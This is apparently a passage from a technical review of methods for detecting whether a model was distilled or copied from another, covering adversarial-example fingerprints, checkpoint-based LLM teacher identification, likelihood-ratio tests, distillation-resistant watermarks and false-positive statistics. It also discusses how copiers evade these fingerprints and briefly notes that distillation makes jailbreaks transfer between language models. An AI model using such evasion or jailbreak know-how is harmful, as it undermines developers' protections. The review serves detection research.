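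Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristic Examples*, tried to reduce false matches by choosing what the fingerprint contains. They started with random noise and changed it until a VGG-16 network confidently gave it a randomly chosen ImageNet label. A VGG-19, which has a similar architecture, gave 47% of these images the same label out of 1,000 possible labels. When they removed 80% of the VGG-16's weights, the pruned network kept the label on only 25% of the images, so the unrelated VGG-19 looked more like a copy than the pruned VGG-16 did.

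Adding small random changes to the VGG-16's weights while making the images helped the fingerprints survive pruning. Removing the images' lowest spatial frequencies, about 0.4% of all frequency components, made them less likely to work on other networks. The improved fingerprints produced no false matches. This is consistent with the suggestion that the model-specific part of a gradient lies mostly in fine detail. But the copies were again pruned versions of the original, so the experiment leaves open whether distillation passes on these details.

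### Conferrable examples

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, search directly for perturbations that have both properties. They call an adversarial example *conferrable* if it transfers with its particular wrong class to distilled copies but not to reference models. For a perturbed image x and a wrong class t, let Transfer(copies) be the share of copies that put x in class t, and define Transfer(references) in the same way. The score is

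Transfer(copies) × (1 − Transfer(references)).

The score is 1 if an adversarial example works on every copy and no reference model. It is 0 if the example works on all the models or none of them, so an example cannot score well merely by failing on the reference models.

Measuring these shares requires training models. Lukas and colleagues took a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 as the teacher. They trained 18 copies on the labels it gave to the training images and 18 reference models on the true labels. After averaging the outputs of each group, they combined the two averages into a differentiable version of the score. They then changed the image by gradient steps that raised this score, moved the teacher away from its original answer and kept the copies' average output close to the teacher's. The class to look for was whichever wrong class the teacher ended up predicting. They kept only examples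 with a score of at least 0.95 on the 36 models.

The examples did less well on new models. When each pixel could change by at most 0.01, they succeeded in 85% of trials on unseen copies and 42% on unseen reference models, for a score of 0.49. With a limit of 0.15, the rates rose to 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. Larger perturbations work on more copies but also on more reference models, as expected from the linear account of transfer. Scores were near-perfect on the 36 training models, so the drop to 0.49 on new ones suggests that the examples had partly adapted to those 36 networks. Lukas and colleagues expect a larger collection of training models to help.

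At the smaller limit, a single success only doubles the odds that a model is a copy. The method works because it uses 100 examples and the average success rate differs between copies and reference models by about 30 percentage points at a limit of 0.025. Lukas and colleagues measured how well the method separates the two groups using the *ROC AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen reference model, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On ten unseen copies and reference models, the ROC AUC was 1.0 for conferrable examples and 0.63 for IPGuard.

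A repeat of the experiment used 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures, a perturbation limit of 0.15 and several architectures. The table shows how often a model gave the fingerprint's wrong class.

| Architecture | Distilled copy | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (same as the teacher) | 97% | 47% |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 47% |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% |

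Every copy scores above every reference model, but the lowest copy and the highest reference model are only 15 points apart. Among models with the same architecture, the gap is 36 to 50 points, so the test would be stronger if the developer knew the suspect model's architecture.

Reference models match the fingerprint at a high rate partly because some classes are similar. Most CIFAR-10 examples in the fingerprint turn an image into a similar class, such as a cat into a dog, and any network that misclassifies a cat is likely to label it a dog. The rate also depends on the training data. Reference models trained on CINIC, which adds ImageNet pictures to CIFAR-10, matched the fingerprint much less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. An independently trained model that learned from the same public dataset as the teacher is therefore the hardest to distinguish from a distilled one, and a test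 calibrated on models with other training data would flag such models as distilled too often.

The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, moderate pruning, a change of architecture and three published methods of copying a model through its answers. It also survived when the copier had true labels for half of the data. It failed in two cases:

- Adversarial training of the copy reduced the success rate to 15% at a limit of 0.025, far below the rate of over 50% on innocent models. The copy was still as accurate as the teacher on clean images, so the copier lost nothing.
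- Starting the copy from a network pretrained on ImageNet pictures, then training it on CIFAR-10 images with the teacher's labels, also removed the fingerprint. The pretrained network exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, which may be too little training to pick up the teacher's weaknesses. With CINIC images instead, the fingerprint survived.

Both failures matter in practice because developers might use adversarial training, a standard defence, for innocent reasons, and many developers now start from pretrained models.

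### Comparing a language model with its earlier version

Some later tests compare models' outputs without using adversarial perturbations. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* generates synthetic images that the suspected student, an image classifier, classifies with high confidence. It then picks the candidate teacher whose outputs on those images are closest to the student's. This requires the student's weights but only query access to the teachers. The method always picks a teacher, even if the suspected student was not distilled from any model, so deciding whether distillation occurred also requires a threshold.

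Language models raise the same problem. Distillation made jailbreaks transfer more readily between language models in the work of Angell and colleagues, but recent detection methods mostly look at how well a suspect predicts the teacher's ordinary text. A high probability alone means little, because some teachers write text that every model finds easy to predict. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* corrects for this with an earlier checkpoint of the suspect. For an answer written by a candidate teacher, the score is

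loss of the earlier checkpoint − loss of the suspect,

where the loss is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.9 on teacher A's answers and 0.7 on teacher B's, which seems to point to B. If the earlier checkpoint's losses were 1.3 and 0.8, the suspect has improved by 0.4 on A and only 0.1 on B, so A is the likelier teacher.

The controlled test used four small base models, three teachers and two sets of mathematical prompts. This produced 24 students, and the analysis included the 19 that distillation had improved. The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19, using prompts from the set that the student had not trained on. Using the student's raw probabilities instead identified the right teacher for under a third of the students of Llama-3.3-70B and for none of the others. With one student, 32 training examples were enough to identify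 each of the three teachers.

It also identified DeepSeek-R1 among ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models. When the test used R1's final answers without the reasoning, it never identified R1. This is a serious limitation because many developers of closed models hide the reasoning.

Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is harder. The paper reports distillation only if the same candidate leads the second-best by significantly more than a threshold on both sets of prompts. It measures false detections by removing the true teacher from the candidates and checking whether the test identifies another as the teacher. The table compares thresholds set without the student under test with thresholds set without any student of its teacher.

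| True teacher | Students detected | False detections, unseen student | False detections, unseen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The test detected the same number of students with both kinds of threshold. Llama-3.3-70B does not write out long reasoning, and it left a much weaker signal than the other two teachers. A threshold low enough to detect its students is too low for students of the other two. The test detected six of the seven public models, with no false detections after R1 was removed.

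Every student in these controls was distilled from some teacher, so the controls measure how often the test picks the wrong teacher, but not how often it wrongly identifies an undistilled model as distilled.

The method also depends on a suitable earlier checkpoint. For Llama students of GPT-OSS-120B, replacing an instruction-tuned checkpoint with a base model lowered the identification rate from 100% to zero. For QwQ-32B, whose training history is unknown, the method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher. The paper describes this result as preliminary because current candidate teachers may themselves have learned from one another.

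### Adding up weak evidence

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) address the problem of correlated evidence by training both kinds of comparison model. Their teacher is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the suspects come from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned 50 copies of the Llama model on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers, each using a random half of the same 500 questions.

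For each question, they measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning, then fitted one normal distribution to the distilled models' results and another to the independent models' results. A suspect's result on that question has a probability density under each distribution. They took the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities and summed it over all 500 questions. This is the odds calculation from before, with the rates estimated separately for each question.

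A single question gave very little evidence of distillation, with an ROC AUC of 0.64 to 0.67. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of independent cases caught at most 10% of distilled ones. Totals over 500 questions separated the two groups of models completely (AUC 1.0).

The sum alone would overstate the evidence if the questions were correlated, so Chen and Du compare the suspect's total with the totals of 50 independent models. If none of the 50 scores as high as the suspect, the p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is the lowest this test can give. Chen and Du also estimate the false-positive rate at about 1 in 50. More independent models would allow a stricter test, but each one has to be trained.

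The test needs the questions used to train the suspect, which a developer might find in its query logs. It also assumes that the suspect's training resembled that of the comparison models. When a suspect learned from paraphrased reasoning, its score fell into the gap between the groups, though the test still flagged it at the 5% level. The independent models learned from reference answers, so the test may partly detect training on long reasoning of any kind. Using students of a different teacher as the comparison would better show whether the signal is specific to this teacher.

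### Watermarks that survive distillation

A developer can also put a signal into the teacher's outputs. A text watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to slightly favour some of the plausible next tokens. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can detect the pattern. A student trained on enough of this text picks up a trace of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

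Chang and colleagues at Meta look for the trace without access to the suspect's weights or probabilities. They collect the suspect's answers to 1,900 prompts and feed them to a fixed small language model, the probe. For each answer, they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the probe's weights, which is the weight change that would make the probe more likely to write that answer. They average these gradients, then do the same for text that the teacher wrote with the real key and with 999 previously unused decoy keys.

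The averages all look alike at first because they mostly reflect mathematics, formatting and ordinary language. Chang and colleagues therefore find the 100 main directions in which the gradients of 43 unwatermarked models vary, and remove them from every average. This resembles subtracting the shared component of an input gradient to expose the model-specific part. If the remainder of the suspect's gradient is closer to the real key's than to any decoy's, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

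They distilled 1,200 students with 24 architectures for each of three versions of the watermark, which differ in how many preceding tokens determine the favoured tokens. The table shows the share of students detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The older method counts the favoured tokens in the suspect model's text.

| Preceding tokens used | Chang and colleagues | Older method |
|---|---|---|
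| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

Most of the students the test missed had also failed to learn the mathematics, so evading the test this way would defeat the purpose of copying. Reinforcement learning after distillation left nearly every student detectable at a 1% false-positive rate. Fine-tuning on other reasoning text hid the trace much better. With the one-token watermark, it cut detection at the same false-positive rate from 100% to 1%, although a test with access to the weights still detected 82% of the students.

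Detection also depends on the share of watermarked text in the training set. With the three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the examples were watermarked, and detected over 90% of students once 75% were. It would probably miss a student trained on the outputs of several teachers, but a few watermarked passages picked up from the web should not trigger it. The test also detects fewer students when the prompts fall outside the subject of the distillation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected students distilled on mathematics in at most 5% of cases when the prompts were about code or general chat, so a negative result does not rule out distillation.

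Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) show in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* that a student image classifier inherits a mark only through the output it imitates. They hid a 64-bit message either in the teacher's logits or in its internal features. Students that matched the features reproduced the feature mark with 2.7% of the bits wrong, while students that matched the logits got 48% wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The reverse held for the logit mark. All the students started from their teacher's initial weights, so sharing a starting point was not enough to transfer a mark. A developer that offers both kinds of output would need to mark both, and the two marks together lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

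### How many innocent models a test needs

Karim and colleagues also tested ten teachers trained without a mark, together with their students, and had no false detections, but ten models are few. If a test flags a share p of the models it should not flag, the chance of no false detections in ten independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 25.9%, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only rates above 25.9%.

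At a false-positive rate of 25.9%, a positive result multiplies the odds of copying by only 3.9, even if the test catches every copy. The same limit applies to the perfect AUC of Lukas and colleagues, which rests on at most ten unseen reference models. A developer would need to test 299 independently trained models without a false positive to lower the upper limit on the false-positive rate to 1%, or 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%. The measured rate applies to the suspect model only if these models resemble it in training data and architecture.

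Decoy keys avoid some of this computation, because generating text with another key takes much less of it than training another model. If a suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to rank first. But this guarantee holds only on average over randomly drawn keys, and a developer uses one key against every suspect. When Chang and colleagues set their threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of 129 sets of text from unwatermarked models, while the worst of 1,000 keys flagged 23% to 26%. In a sample of that size, chance alone could raise the worst key's rate to about 13.5%. Karim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a larger test, where two keys produced the few false positives. A developer can test a key on unwatermarked models before using it, but the number of such models again limits how low a false-positive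 rate the test can establish.
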